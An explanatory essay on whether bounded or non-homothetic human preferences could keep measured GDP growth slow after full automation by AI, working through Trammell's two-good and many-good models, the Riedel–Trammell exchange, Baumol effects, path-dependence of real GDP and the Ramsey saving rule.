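# Whether human preferences limit economic growth after transformative AI

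## Why preferences might matter once machines can do all the work

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output over time. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for more than a century, doubling about every 35 years. Economists who study artificial intelligence ask whether growth could become many times faster. They focus mainly on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and on its limiting case, full automation, in which machines can do every task that people do in production and research, including making more machines. The supply of workers would then no longer depend on births, because factories could build machines to do the work.

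Forecasts differ on how soon this might happen. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) collect predictions from people in the AI industry of 10 to 100 percent growth a year, but themselves expect something like 4 or 5 percent over the next ten to fifteen years. At the Federal Reserve, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find only small effects on aggregate productivity so far. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects weak links to delay the large gains, because the tasks that still need people hold back all the others until machines can do nearly everything. The assumption of full automation settles these arguments about production but leaves open the question of demand, which is what robots that build robots would produce more and more of, and who would want it.

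*Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) takes this puzzle to its extreme by imagining two companies with no outside customers. One turns steel into mining robots, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and they trade with each other and expand forever. It argues that companies are created to sell to people, or to companies that do, so such a loop would need an accident or a very rich eccentric. But if the economy ultimately serves human customers and grows far faster than their number, a few billion people have to find uses for the output of a galaxy, and the essay offers no strong example of one (its best is glacier water from Pluto).

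### The growth argument

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) makes the case for very fast growth using an economy with K robots that can produce everything, including new robots. Each robot produces A units of output a year, where one unit is the amount needed to make one robot, so total output is AK. The owners (the people, institutions or AI systems that decide how the economy's capital and income are used) put a fraction s of that output into new robots and consume the rest. This adds sAK robots a year to the existing K, so the number of robots grows at a rate of sA. Output grows at the same rate because it is proportional to the number of robots. If a fraction d of the robots wears out every year, the growth rate is sA − d.

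If an economy has a million robots and each can produce the equivalent of one robot a year, A is 1. Suppose the owners reinvest 30 percent of output each year and a tenth of the robots wear out. In the first year the economy builds 300,000 robots, loses 100,000 and has 700,000 units of output left for consumption. It ends the year with 1.2 million robots, which is growth of 20 percent. At that pace output doubles in a little under four years and grows about sixfold in ten. If the owners reinvest half instead, growth is 40 percent and output doubles in about two years. This growth requires no new inventions. If inventions also raise A, the growth rate increases.

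Estimates for the real economy are similar or higher. A scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, reproduced in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), has steady growth of 18 percent a year once automation is complete. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a robot that earns twice its price every year, though that return would fall as it attracted investment in more robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids the problem of prices by using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that with 2017 production methods and no human labor, physical output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if the owners reinvested only half of it. Americans today consume about four-fifths of what they produce because, Binder argues, more factories would be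 useless without workers to staff them.

The fullest review of the theory is *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), since published in the *Annual Review of Economics*. In the standard models it covers, capital and labor are complements today, so the scarcer input limits output. A second excavator, for example, is of little use without a second driver. Once machines can replace the driver, the sA argument applies. Trammell and Korinek find that this result is robust when production is automated. Automating research alone is less certain to produce it, because ideas may get harder to find, or experiments may have to run one after another however many researchers there are.

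Limited natural resources weaken the argument, but growth could still be fast. Suppose land and other fixed resources always earn 5 percent of income, somewhat more than they earn now, and machines earn practically all the rest. Growth then settles at the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05, or twenty times that rate. With capital earning about a third of income, as today, the same formula gives about one and a half times. A resource that nothing could replace would eventually stop growth, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that any such resource will limit growth in the foreseeable future. They point out that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

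Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as annual world output at least 30 percent above its previous peak. They too conclude that standard models predict such growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Of the nine objections they examine, one concerns people's preference for human-made goods, and the others are mostly about regulation, bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

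### Where the models leave preferences out

Preferences enter the sA argument at two points. The first is s, because people must choose to reinvest output rather than consume it. Trammell and Korinek examine this choice and find that owners' declining eagerness to consume more would stop the acceleration only if the decline sped up without limit as they grew richer. The second is the treatment of output. In the formula, a unit of output can become a robot or a unit of consumption, and there is only one kind of consumption. Such an economy can grow only by making more of the same thing, so the model cannot represent a preference for something else.

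Models with many goods usually avoid the question by assuming homothetic preferences, which means that rich and poor people divide their budgets among goods in the same proportions. If a family that spends $30,000 a year spends a fifth of it on food, a family that spends $3 million also spends a fifth on food, or $600,000. Formally, preferences are homothetic if they can be represented by a score that doubles when the quantity of every good doubles. Nobody believes that people's preferences are actually like this. Trammell remarks that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving.

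Economists keep the assumption that everyone has the same homothetic preferences because it lets them combine the many goods into one index, of which more is always better. The index's value depends only on what people consume now, not on the order in which the goods became plentiful. Without the assumption, both properties can fail. Trammell argues that growth in an automated economy could then be slower or faster than the simple formula implies, depending on whether people shift their spending toward goods whose production expands slowly or quickly.

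### Wants that level off

Economists use the terms utility and marginal utility to explain how preferences might limit growth. Utility is a number that represents how far a person's preferences are satisfied. If someone would rather spend an evening with friends than own another coat, the evening gives them more utility. Marginal utility is the extra utility from a little more of a good, or from a little more spending in general. On a cold night, the first blanket adds a lot of utility and the fourth adds very little.

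Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds nothing. A cook stops adding salt once the soup tastes right, and would stop at the same point if salt were free. Bounded utility, by contrast, keeps rising with consumption but never passes some ceiling. Each album added to a listener's music library helps a little, because it might be the right one for some mood, so the listener always prefers a larger library. But a day has only so many hours, so no library can raise the day's enjoyment past a certain level. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about growth depends on the difference, so the numerical example below compares them with a kind of utility that has no ceiling.

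| Units consumed | Satiated at 10 units | Bounded, with a ceiling of 1 | Unbounded (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 6.9 |

Only the differences within a column are meaningful. A person with the satiated utility gains nothing from an eleventh unit. With the bounded utility (units divided by units plus one), more units always add utility, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a hundredth of the whole range. With the logarithmic utility, each tenfold increase adds the same amount. So an owner who is satiated in everything can switch off the robot factory at no loss, while an owner whose utility is bounded but not satiated would give up some further gains. Whether those gains are worth waiting for depends on how fast they shrink.

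Curvature, written θ, is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. Suppose two people with the same tastes each receive $100, and one spends $30,000 a year while the other spends $60,000. The gift is worth half as much to the richer person if θ is 1, and a quarter as much if θ is 2. Utility has a ceiling if θ is constant and above 1. If θ is constant at 1 or below, utility rises without limit as consumption grows, though at exactly 1 it rises only as slowly as the last column of the table shows.

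### What real GDP growth measures

None of this would show up in a count of robots. It shows up in real GDP growth, which is the average growth rate of the quantities of all final goods, each weighted by its current share of spending. In symbols,

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + … ,

where g₁ is the growth rate of the first good's quantity and σ₁ its spending share, the fraction of all spending that goes to it. A good with a fifth of all spending adds 0.2 percent to real GDP when its quantity rises by 1 percent. If its share has shrunk to a thousandth, even a doubling adds only a tenth of a percent. The weights come from what buyers spend, so wants are part of the measurement from the start.

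Final goods include investment goods as well as consumption. A robot that a factory buys counts in GDP in the year it is made, even if no household is better off. Suppose consumer goods make up 60 percent of spending and grow by 2 percent a year, while robots and factories make up 40 percent and grow by 50 percent. Real GDP then grows by about 21 percent, nearly all of it in machines. So even if consumers are content with what they have, measured growth won't fall unless the owners also stop building. Data-center construction is a current example, though it counts toward American GDP only to the extent that the work and equipment are American. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the construction itself adds only about 0.3 percent to GDP, because the builders buy most of the equipment abroad.

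Real GDP also does not measure how well people live when preferences are non-homothetic. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to infer living standards from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Their main estimate is that the lifetime utility of Americans has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations from consumption give about a doubling. The result is sensitive to the interest rate, and a rate four percentage points higher would turn the gain into a fall of more than half. But whatever the exact estimate, the gap arises because people can gain a great deal from new goods that add little to the average growth rate. Living standards could therefore still rise a lot after full automation even if GDP grew slowly. Binder does not convert his figures for physical output into GDP at all, because an industrial explosion would upend the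 prices that any conversion needs.

### Three claims about the long run

The first claim to test is that measured growth reflects the values of those who control the economy. Jess Riedel made this claim in February 2025, in a comment on Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). He wrote that slow growth after full automation would imply something odd about the utility of "the beings controlling the economy", who need not be human. The claim is partly true by arithmetic, because the weights in the GDP formula are spending shares, and whoever spends sets them. But it could fail because the growth rates of individual goods also depend on technology.

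A narrower claim is that bounded human utility limits growth. Trammell guesses that people's utility from the goods available today has a ceiling, and he uses models with two or more goods to show how growth could then stay slow even when machines do all the work. He thinks economists overlook this possibility, but he does not consider it a very strong reason to expect slow growth. He also guesses that new goods could raise the ceiling, as they may have many times before. His forecasts therefore span a wide range. In 2026 he gave even odds that real GDP growth will never exceed about ten times its present rate, but he treated a rate millions of times higher as a natural central case if full automation arrives.

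The remaining claim is that unbounded goals could keep growth rapid. A goal is unbounded if more resources always advance it, without approaching a ceiling. Riedel's examples are exploring the Andromeda galaxy and building Jupiter brains, which are planet-sized computers. As long as some people want such things enough, he expects rapid growth to continue until the speed of light or some other physical limit prevents it. This claim and the one about bounded utility can both be true if some owners have bounded goals and others have unbounded ones. Growth then depends on how much of the economy each group owns.

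"Long run" refers to two periods here. In the decades after full automation, matter and energy are still plentiful, and human wants could be the main limit on growth. In the later centuries, physical limits constrain growth whatever people want. The second period is closer than it sounds. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's figure of about 10⁷⁰ atoms in our galaxy. An economy growing at 20 percent a year, as in the example with a million robots, would multiply its output by that number in less than 900 years.

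## How spending shares turn wants into a growth rate

In the formula for real GDP growth, technology mostly determines how fast each good's quantity grows, and wants determine how much that growth counts. The weighting happens in ordinary shopping. Someone who gets more from another dollar of coffee than from another dollar of bread will buy more coffee and less bread, until the last dollar does equally well on either. At that point prices are proportional to marginal utilities. If one more bag of coffee adds three times as much utility as one more loaf, it also costs three times as much. Spending on a good is its price times its quantity, so the spending share of a good is

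σ₁ = (quantity of good 1 × marginal utility of good 1) ÷ (the same product, summed over all goods).

As machines make more of a good, its quantity rises and its marginal utility falls. The good's share of spending depends on the product of the two, which grows if curvature (θ, the percentage fall in marginal utility for a 1 percent rise in quantity) is below 1, stays the same if θ is 1, and shrinks if θ is above 1. A constant θ above 1 also gives utility a ceiling. So a good whose utility has a ceiling tends to become a smaller share of GDP as it becomes plentiful, as long as people have other things to buy.

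If people have only one good to buy, a limit on how much it can benefit them has no effect on measured growth. The good's share of spending is 1 whatever its marginal utility, so GDP grows as fast as its quantity. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell illustrates this by imagining that the people of the Golden Horde, a Mongol empire, could consume only horses. Ten horses are better than five and count as twice the GDP. A million are better still, but no number of horses would make life as good as a middle-class American's today. GDP could therefore grow forever while people's lives barely improved.

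### The two-good economy

Trammell gives a simple example with a second good in his February 2025 post. The population is fixed, people consume everything the economy makes, and each person's utility is

log(x₁) + x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods. The marginal utility of good 1 is 1/x₁, so it halves whenever the quantity doubles. The marginal utility of good 2 is always 1. Good 1 could stand for everything people buy today, and good 2 for something nobody has invented yet.

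At first only good 1 exists. The economy makes 2 percent more of it each year, so GDP grows by 2 percent. When each person has exactly one unit of it, a technological advance automates production and makes good 2 possible. A unit of either good costs the same to make, and each now has a marginal utility of 1, so people start out indifferent between them.

For the next 14 years, the capacity to make either good grows by 30 percent a year. A second unit of good 1 would add less utility than a unit of good 2, so people put all the new capacity into good 2. With continuous compounding, capacity multiplies by about 67, so each person ends up with 1 unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2. GDP grows by 30 percent a year throughout, much as the robot argument implies.

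Then productivity at making good 1 starts to double every year, while productivity at making good 2 stops improving. Each time the price of good 1 halves, people buy twice as much of it. Its marginal utility falls by half, in line with its price, so they have no reason to shift spending between the two goods. They keep buying 66 units of good 2 and spending the price of one unit of good 2 on good 1. Good 1's share of spending therefore stays at 1/67, so doubling its quantity each year raises GDP by 100/67, or about 1.5 percent. GDP growth is slower than before automation, although nobody has lost anything.

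Without good 2, GDP growth would have been 2 percent, then 30 percent, then 100 percent, but people would have been much worse off. By year 14, they would have had 67 units of good 1 and a utility of 4.2, compared with a utility of 66 in the economy with both goods. From then on, good 1 doubles every year in both economies, which adds about 0.7 to utility each year. The economy with both goods therefore stays about 62 points ahead, even though its GDP grows by 1.5 percent a year and the other's grows by 100 percent.

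The result depends heavily on the assumption that good 2 stops improving. GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of the goods, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If the quantity of good 2 had kept growing by even 20 percent a year, GDP would have grown by at least 20 percent a year. For GDP to grow slowly after full automation, people must spend a large share of their money on something whose quantity grows slowly.

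### How fast utility nears its ceiling

Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and in the example good 2 only divides the growth rate by a constant, so if the growth of good 1 sped up without limit, GDP growth would too, at 1/67 of the pace. Trammell adds that if the utility of good 1 had a ceiling, GDP growth would fall to zero even if good 1 grew hyperbolically, meaning so fast that its quantity becomes infinite by a definite date. Whether it would depends on how quickly utility approaches the ceiling.

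Good 1's contribution to GDP growth is its share times its growth rate. Total spending is enough to buy 67 units of good 2, so the share is x₁ times the marginal utility of good 1, divided by 67. The growth rate is the number of units added per year, divided by x₁. When these are multiplied, x₁ cancels, which leaves

contribution of good 1 = (utility that good 1 adds per year) ÷ 67.

Suppose the quantity of good 1 becomes infinite on some date, and before then equals 1 divided by the number of years left. One year before that date, people have 1 unit and the quantity is growing 100 percent a year. A tenth of a year before, they have 10 units and it is growing 1,000 percent a year. The table shows how much good 1 then adds to GDP growth under three utility functions.

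| Quantity of good 1 | Its growth rate per year | Added to GDP growth if utility is log(x) | if utility is −1/x | if utility is 1 − e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1,000% | 15% | 1.5% | 0.007% |
| 100 | 10,000% | 149% | 1.5% | practically 0 |

The last two functions both have ceilings. With 1 − e^(−x), a person with 10 units is within a twenty-thousandth of the ceiling, so even explosive growth in the quantity adds almost no utility. With −1/x, utility approaches its ceiling of zero more slowly, so hyperbolic growth raises utility at a steady pace until the final date, and the contribution to GDP growth stays constant. The curvature θ is fixed at 2 for −1/x, but for 1 − e^(−x) it equals x, so it rises as the quantity grows.

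In both cases the ceiling limits the total. Someone with 1 unit of good 1 and a utility of −1/x is one point below the ceiling. Good 1 can therefore add only about 1/67, or 1.5 percent, to GDP from then on, however many units the machines make. (The spending it frees up buys one more unit of good 2, which adds about as much again.) The speed of production determines only whether this growth takes one year or a century. A ceiling on the utility of existing goods could still allow a short burst of fast growth, but fast growth could last only if spending moves to other goods that are growing fast.

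### Food and string quartets

Trammell and Jones use a more familiar pair of goods, food and string quartet performances. Nobody gets unlimited enjoyment from eating apples or from hearing the same piece again on the same day, so the enjoyment from each good has its own ceiling. Food is available from the start, and string quartets come later. In the version in Trammell's August 2026 essay, the quantity of food grows by 5 percent a year, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year once there are more than a handful.

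Before quartets exist, GDP grows by 5 percent a year. Afterward, its growth rate is an average of food's 5 percent and quartets' 1 percent, weighted by their shares of spending. The marginal utility of food falls quickly because its quantity grows quickly, so performances become steadily more expensive relative to food and take up more of the budget. Suppose curvature is 2 for both goods and people at some point spend equally on each, so GDP grows by 3 percent a year. Food's share of spending then falls to about 12 percent after 50 years and below 2 percent after a century, when GDP is growing by 1.1 percent a year. In the long run, nearly all spending goes to quartets and growth approaches 1 percent.

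This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Spending shifts toward goods whose production improves slowly, which pulls down average growth. The effect requires curvature above 1. If curvature were one half for both goods, people would spend a larger share of their money on food as it got cheaper, and GDP growth would climb back toward 5 percent. The same two technologies can therefore produce growth near 1 percent or near 5 percent, depending on what people want.

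People in the example are better off with quartets, but GDP eventually becomes arbitrarily higher if nobody ever invents them. Trammell extends the idea to a long list of potential inventions. The quantity of food grows by 5 percent a year, string quartets by 5/2 percent, haircuts by 5/3 percent, and so on. If people invent the first n goods, long-run GDP growth is 5/n percent a year, so each further invention slows growth even though it makes people better off.

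The list looks contrived, but Trammell offers two reasons why later goods might really grow more slowly. If the number of researchers is fixed, they are spread across more products over time, so each product improves more slowly. And where producers learn by making things, a new good starts at a disadvantage because nobody has made much of it yet. But he also points out that semiconductors are a recent invention and their output grows much faster than that of musical performances. The history of technology doesn't show whether output of the goods that AI makes possible will grow quickly, like that of semiconductors, or slowly, like that of musical performances.

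### Goods that become free in turn

In the examples so far, GDP grows slowly because output of one good grows slowly. Trammell's most elaborate example instead has an endless series of goods, and productivity in making every one of them grows hyperbolically until the good is free. He compares this to books. Anyone can open as many copies of the *Canterbury Tales* in a browser as they like, so in a sense the supply has already exploded. But readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce, rather than on more copies.

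In the model, good n becomes free in year n, and until then its price is proportional to the time remaining. Each good gives utility 1 − e^(−x), and total utility is the sum across goods. At any moment, people have unlimited amounts of the goods that are already free and spend money only on goods that will become free within the next year, because later goods are still too expensive to be worth buying. The table shows a single good as the date it becomes free approaches. A spending weight of 1 is the average for the goods people are buying.

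| Years until free | Quantity bought | Spending weight | Growth in quantity per year | Weight × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% | 400% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% | 400% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% | 400% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% | 400% |

A good's share of spending starts near zero, when the good is expensive and people buy very little of it. The share peaks when they have one unit, where curvature passes 1, and then falls back to zero as they approach the ceiling. The growth rates of all goods, weighted by their spending shares, always add up to 400 percent a year, so GDP grows at that constant rate. The quantity of every good eventually explodes, but by then people spend almost nothing on it.

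The 400 percent figure depends on how fast goods along the line become free. If they became free half as fast, GDP would grow by 200 percent a year. So the example explains why growth might hold steady while production of every good accelerates, but it does not by itself give a reason to expect slow growth. If machines sped up the whole line a hundredfold, GDP growth would rise a hundredfold too. Trammell makes a similar argument that robots working at a hundred times human speed could bring about in ten years what would otherwise have taken a thousand. But he cautions that some technological development may have to happen one step after another, however many robots take part, and that robots might change which goods appear as well as how soon.

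Trammell suspects that something like this line of goods helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since their populations stopped growing quickly. In the Epoch AI interview, he says a typical product goes from a small share of spending when it is new and expensive to a large share, and then back to a small one, as food has. He calls the result a Baumol effect that can continue after full automation. When the interviewer, Anson Ho, asked for numbers on this rise and fall, Trammell said he should look into it more quantitatively and mentioned work by the economist James Bessen. He also said it would be "pretty weird" if the effect kept growth as low as it is today indefinitely.

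The economist Ryo Horii reached a similar idea separately in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2023). In standard theories, steady growth requires the quantity, quality or variety of goods to increase exponentially, which happens only if certain spillovers have almost exactly the right strength. Horii proposes instead that a constant number of new goods arrives in each period, and shows how measured GDP can still grow at a steady rate. If that is how past growth worked, a century of steady growth is weaker evidence about the underlying pace of production than it appears.

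### The order in which goods arrive

A measure is path-dependent if its value depends on the route taken as well as on the start and end points. Real GDP is path-dependent unless everyone has the same, unchanging homothetic preferences, because each good's growth is weighted by that good's share of spending at the time. GDP rises a lot if good 1 becomes plentiful while people spend most of their money on it, but hardly at all if the same increase comes after they have shifted their spending to something else.

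The utility function from the two-good economy shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each person starts with 1 unit of good 1 and no good 2, and ends up with 100 units of good 1 and 66 of good 2, whichever good grows first. If good 1 grows first, it accounts for all spending, so GDP rises 100-fold. The arrival of good 2 then multiplies GDP by 67, leaving it 6,700 times as high as at the start. If good 2 arrives first, GDP also rises 67-fold at that stage, but good 1 then accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so its hundredfold increase adds only 7 percent. GDP ends up 72 times as high as at the start.

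A temporary change in what people buy can also have a lasting effect on GDP. Suppose people in Trammell's food economy invent string quartets, enjoy them for a few decades and then give them up. They end up with the same food as if quartets had never existed, but GDP is lower. Food growth counted for less while people were also spending on quartets, and the disappearance of quartets lowered GDP further.

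In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell asks listeners to imagine an alternative United States that is identical to the real one in 1950 and again in 2025. In between, the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006, and wealth passes through different hands. He says that with preferences like ours, you could get any growth figure by choosing the right history, even if statisticians measured everything perfectly. He concludes that real GDP isn't a quantity at all. Ho accepts the substance of the argument but disputes the word, because physicists also have quantities that depend on the path taken. The work done in moving an object can depend on its path, while other quantities, like internal energy, depend only on its current state.

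Baqaee and Burstein show that real GDP becomes an unreliable measure of production when supply and demand shift together. Their example is the Covid-19 crisis, when people's wants changed at the same time as their ability to produce. Something similar could happen during automation if new goods change what people spend on while machines change which goods are cheap.

One possible fix is to hold the weights constant by valuing everything at one year's prices. John Wentworth, in *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, observes that real GDP growth "mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized", since goods whose prices collapse end up with almost no weight. He suggests that GDP at 1960 prices would better convey how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. But fixed prices can exaggerate growth as much as moving weights understate it. A transistor cost about $1,000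 in 1949, and factories now make nearly 10²¹ of them a year. At 1949 prices, those transistors would be worth about 10²⁴ dollars, many billions of times the value of everything the world produced in 1949. Trammell's counterexample is a future in which caviar is very cheap and cars run on it. At today's caviar prices, GDP would balloon, though the world wouldn't look especially strange.

### Would automation change what people want to buy?

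The transistor calculation comes from Jess Riedel, whose comment under Trammell's 2025 post led to a long exchange between them. Riedel first objected that the two-good example is the Baumol effect, and that the result has little to do with automation or the invention of good 2. To show this, he made good 2 available from the beginning. Productivity grows at a rate r₁ for good 1 and at a much slower rate r₂ for good 2. People ignore good 2 at first because good 1 is worth more to them. Once they have enough of good 1, they begin to buy good 2, and good 1's share of spending shrinks as e^(−r₂t), where t is the time since they began buying good 2. GDP growth falls from r₁ to r₂ without any new invention.

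If r₁ is 10 percent and r₂ is 1 percent, good 1's share falls to half after about 70 years, when GDP growth is 5.5 percent. Riedel then models automation as an increase in both rates. If automation multiplies each rate by five just as people begin to buy good 2, growth jumps to 50 percent and then declines toward 5 percent, entirely because of the shape of people's utility. That is slower than the original 10 percent, but five times the 1 percent that growth would have approached without automation.

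Riedel concludes that the past remains a reasonable guide. There might be other points at which people's spending turns toward slow-growing goods, but he sees no reason to expect one just when automation arrives. For the same reason, he thinks slow growth would show that whoever controls the economy has odd wants. If production could speed up across the economy and measured growth still stayed low, the owners would have to care mainly about the few goods whose production hadn't sped up.

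Trammell agreed that his example was "basically Baumol", but he thought it still mattered because arguments about AI usually focus on whether goods that need human workers, such as handicrafts, will hold growth back. Others reply that no such good seems important enough to do this. Trammell argued that the same drag can appear even when machines make everything, because the technology behind automation may also create goods that would otherwise never have existed. In that case, it would be no coincidence if spending changed direction around the time production sped up.

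He accepted that if AI merely replaced every worker, factory part and inventor with a faster version, the economy would follow its old path more quickly, so the past would be a good guide and growth would rise a lot. But he doubted that the path would stay the same. At 30 percent growth, the economy is soon hundreds or thousands of times larger. Spending could shift toward slower-growing goods at any point in that expansion, far beyond what we can learn from today's spending.

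Riedel questioned whether automation could create a good in this sense, since it normally makes it cheaper to produce things people could already produce in at least small amounts. He asked what product would be impossible without full automation, even with unlimited time, and could think only of "artisanal human paintings depicting the real-world otherwise-fully-autonomous economy". If the economy could have made good 2 without full automation, people would eventually have turned to it anyway, and growth would have been just as slow. The first version of the post, *The ambiguous effect of full automation on GDP growth* (2025), had said that full automation both sped up production of good 1 and made good 2 possible. In response, Trammell attributed these effects to a broader technological advance and changed the title to name new goods as a separate cause alongside full automation.

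They also disagreed about the mathematics. Riedel suspected that when total utility is a sum over separate goods, automation could have this effect only if some goods had much more sharply diminishing returns than others, or if productivity came to grow in radically different ways. Trammell disagreed and gave a counterexample in which every good has the same bounded utility function and the same hyperbolic growth, but at staggered dates, so GDP grows only exponentially. The line of goods that become free in turn is one such economy. The counterexample answers Riedel's conjecture about what is possible, but its GDP grows at the same rate throughout and nothing in it corresponds to the arrival of automation, so it gives no particular reason to expect a slowdown when automation arrives.

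The remaining disagreement was over likelihood. Trammell doesn't find it implausible that the advances behind full automation will also bring slow-growing goods that absorb much of people's spending. But he would be surprised if this alone outweighed the direct boost to production, and he notes that new goods could just as well grow faster than average and raise GDP growth. Riedel expects the economy to work much as it did before automation, unless productivity grows at extremely different rates across goods. He thinks that finding out what people and superhuman AIs want would reduce the uncertainty more than studying less extreme differences in productivity, and that people could learn a good deal just by examining their own preferences. That may be difficult, because 25 years of 30 percent annual growth would make the economy about 700 times as large, and most people have little idea what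 they would want with 700 times their present income.

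## Whether bounded utility makes people stop saving and growing

In Trammell's examples, the quantity of each good grows at an assumed rate. But machines multiply only if their owners keep reinvesting instead of consuming, and an owner whose utility is already close to its ceiling might see little reason to reinvest. If enough owners stopped, growth would end even in an economy with a single good, where spending can't shift between goods and slow growth.

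### The saving rule

Suppose an owner gives up one unit of consumption this year and invests it at a return of r. Next year the owner can consume 1 + r extra units. Two things make waiting less attractive. The owner may be impatient and value next year's utility less than this year's, by a percentage written ρ. And if the owner will be richer next year anyway, each extra unit will add less utility. Saving more is worthwhile as long as the extra units add more than the sacrifice costs, so the owner keeps shifting consumption into the future until

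marginal utility this year = marginal utility next year × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + ρ).

Marginal utility therefore falls by about r − ρ a year. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) derived this condition in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*. Since marginal utility falls by θ percent whenever consumption rises by 1 percent, it follows that

growth rate of consumption = (r − ρ) ÷ θ.

With a return of 30 percent and impatience of 1 percent, consumption grows by 29 percent a year if θ is 1, by 14.5 percent if θ is 2 and by 7.25 percent if θ is 4. Utility has a ceiling in the last two cases, but growth never stops. If the owners live off their capital, they always save the same share of its earnings after wear and tear, even as they approach the ceiling. That share is (r − ρ) ÷ (rθ), or 97 percent, 48 percent and 24 percent for the three values of θ.

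People close to the utility ceiling keep saving because compound returns make up for how little utility each extra unit of consumption adds. After 50 years of growth at 14.5 percent, with continuous compounding, consumption is about 1,400 times as high as at the start, and another unit adds only a two-millionth as much utility as it did then. But a unit invested at the start has grown to 3.3 million units, which together add about 1.65 times the utility of the unit given up. Discounting for 50 years of impatience makes that gain equal to the utility given up.

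The same rule can describe growth today. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) assumes a θ of 2 and a return of 6 percent, and sets impatience at about 1.7 percent to match American consumption growth of about 2.1 percent a year. If only the return changed, to 30 percent, the same people would choose growth of about 14 percent a year. For growth to stay near 2 percent at that return, θ would have to be about 14.

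Growth does end under this rule if the return on capital falls to the rate of impatience. That could happen if machines ran short of land or energy, but then resources would limit growth rather than people's preferences.

### Curvature that keeps rising

All of this assumes that θ stays constant as people get richer. With the bounded utility function 1 − e^(−x), θ rises with consumption, because each additional unit lowers marginal utility by the same proportion. An owner who follows the saving rule then adds the same number of units to consumption every year, so consumption rises forever but its growth rate falls toward zero. Adding one unit a year is 10 percent growth when consumption is 10 units, but 1 percent when it is 100.

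Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, describe a family of such paths. They call growth regular if the percentage rate at which the growth rate declines is proportional to the growth rate itself, and they call the constant of proportionality the damping coefficient. The coefficient is 0 for exponential growth and 1 for growth by constant amounts, and growth approaches complete stagnation as the coefficient goes to infinity. For any finite coefficient, output eventually passes every level, though it may take a very long time.

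Combining this with the saving rule shows how preferences could produce each path. If curvature rises as a power of consumption, the exponent is the damping coefficient. In the table, everyone starts with a θ of 2 and growth of 14.5 percent, and the return and impatience are the same as before.

| As consumption grows, curvature | Consumption after 50 years | Growth rate then | Consumption after 100 years | Growth rate then |
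|---|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 2 | 1,400 times today's | 14.5% | 2 million times | 14.5% |
| rises with the square root of consumption | 21 times | 3.1% | 68 times | 1.8% |
| rises in proportion to consumption | 8 times | 1.8% | 16 times | 0.9% |
| becomes infinite at 1.5 times today's consumption | 1.5 times | practically 0 | 1.5 times | practically 0 |

If the curvature of utility rises in proportion to consumption, owners need to invest only a fixed amount each year. Investment falls from about a third of output to less than 6 percent after 50 years, so GDP growth fades along with consumption growth. A rising return on capital could offset this, but it would have to exceed an absurd 40,000 percent a year after 50 years to keep consumption growing at 14.5 percent.

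Some economists think rich countries already grow by a roughly constant amount each year. The Edge Markets' *Economics might be very wrong about growth* reports a study of 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013, in which a straight line fitted GDP per person better than exponential growth in all but two countries. Groth and colleagues fit their formula to OECD countries after the Second World War and get damping coefficients from 0.17 for Britain to 1.43 for Germany. But Germany's fitted path starts with 12.4 percent growth in 1951, when the country was still rebuilding. Groth and colleagues also don't claim that damping fits the data better than a return to steady exponential growth. In their three detailed models, the slowdown comes from production, for example because the number of potential researchers stops growing. So linear GDP growth is weak evidence that people are running out of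 things they want.

### Ramsey's Bliss

Ramsey assumed that enjoyment could not rise without limit, because he thought economic causes alone could do only so much for people. He called the highest rate of enjoyment a community could obtain "Bliss". A community might reach Bliss because more capital would no longer increase its income or leisure, or because it had no use for more of either. It would then stop saving, and growth would end. But it might also approach Bliss forever without reaching it.

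Ramsey considered it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyment less than earlier enjoyment. For a community without impatience, he found that

saving per year × marginal utility = Bliss − present utility per year.

John Maynard Keynes gave Frank Ramsey a simple explanation of how much a community should save. If a community that saves £300 a year saves £1 less this year, it will reach every later stage of its progress 1/300 of a year late. It gains the utility of spending £1 but loses 1/300 of the yearly difference between Bliss, the highest attainable utility, and its present utility. At the best level of saving, the gain and the loss are equal.

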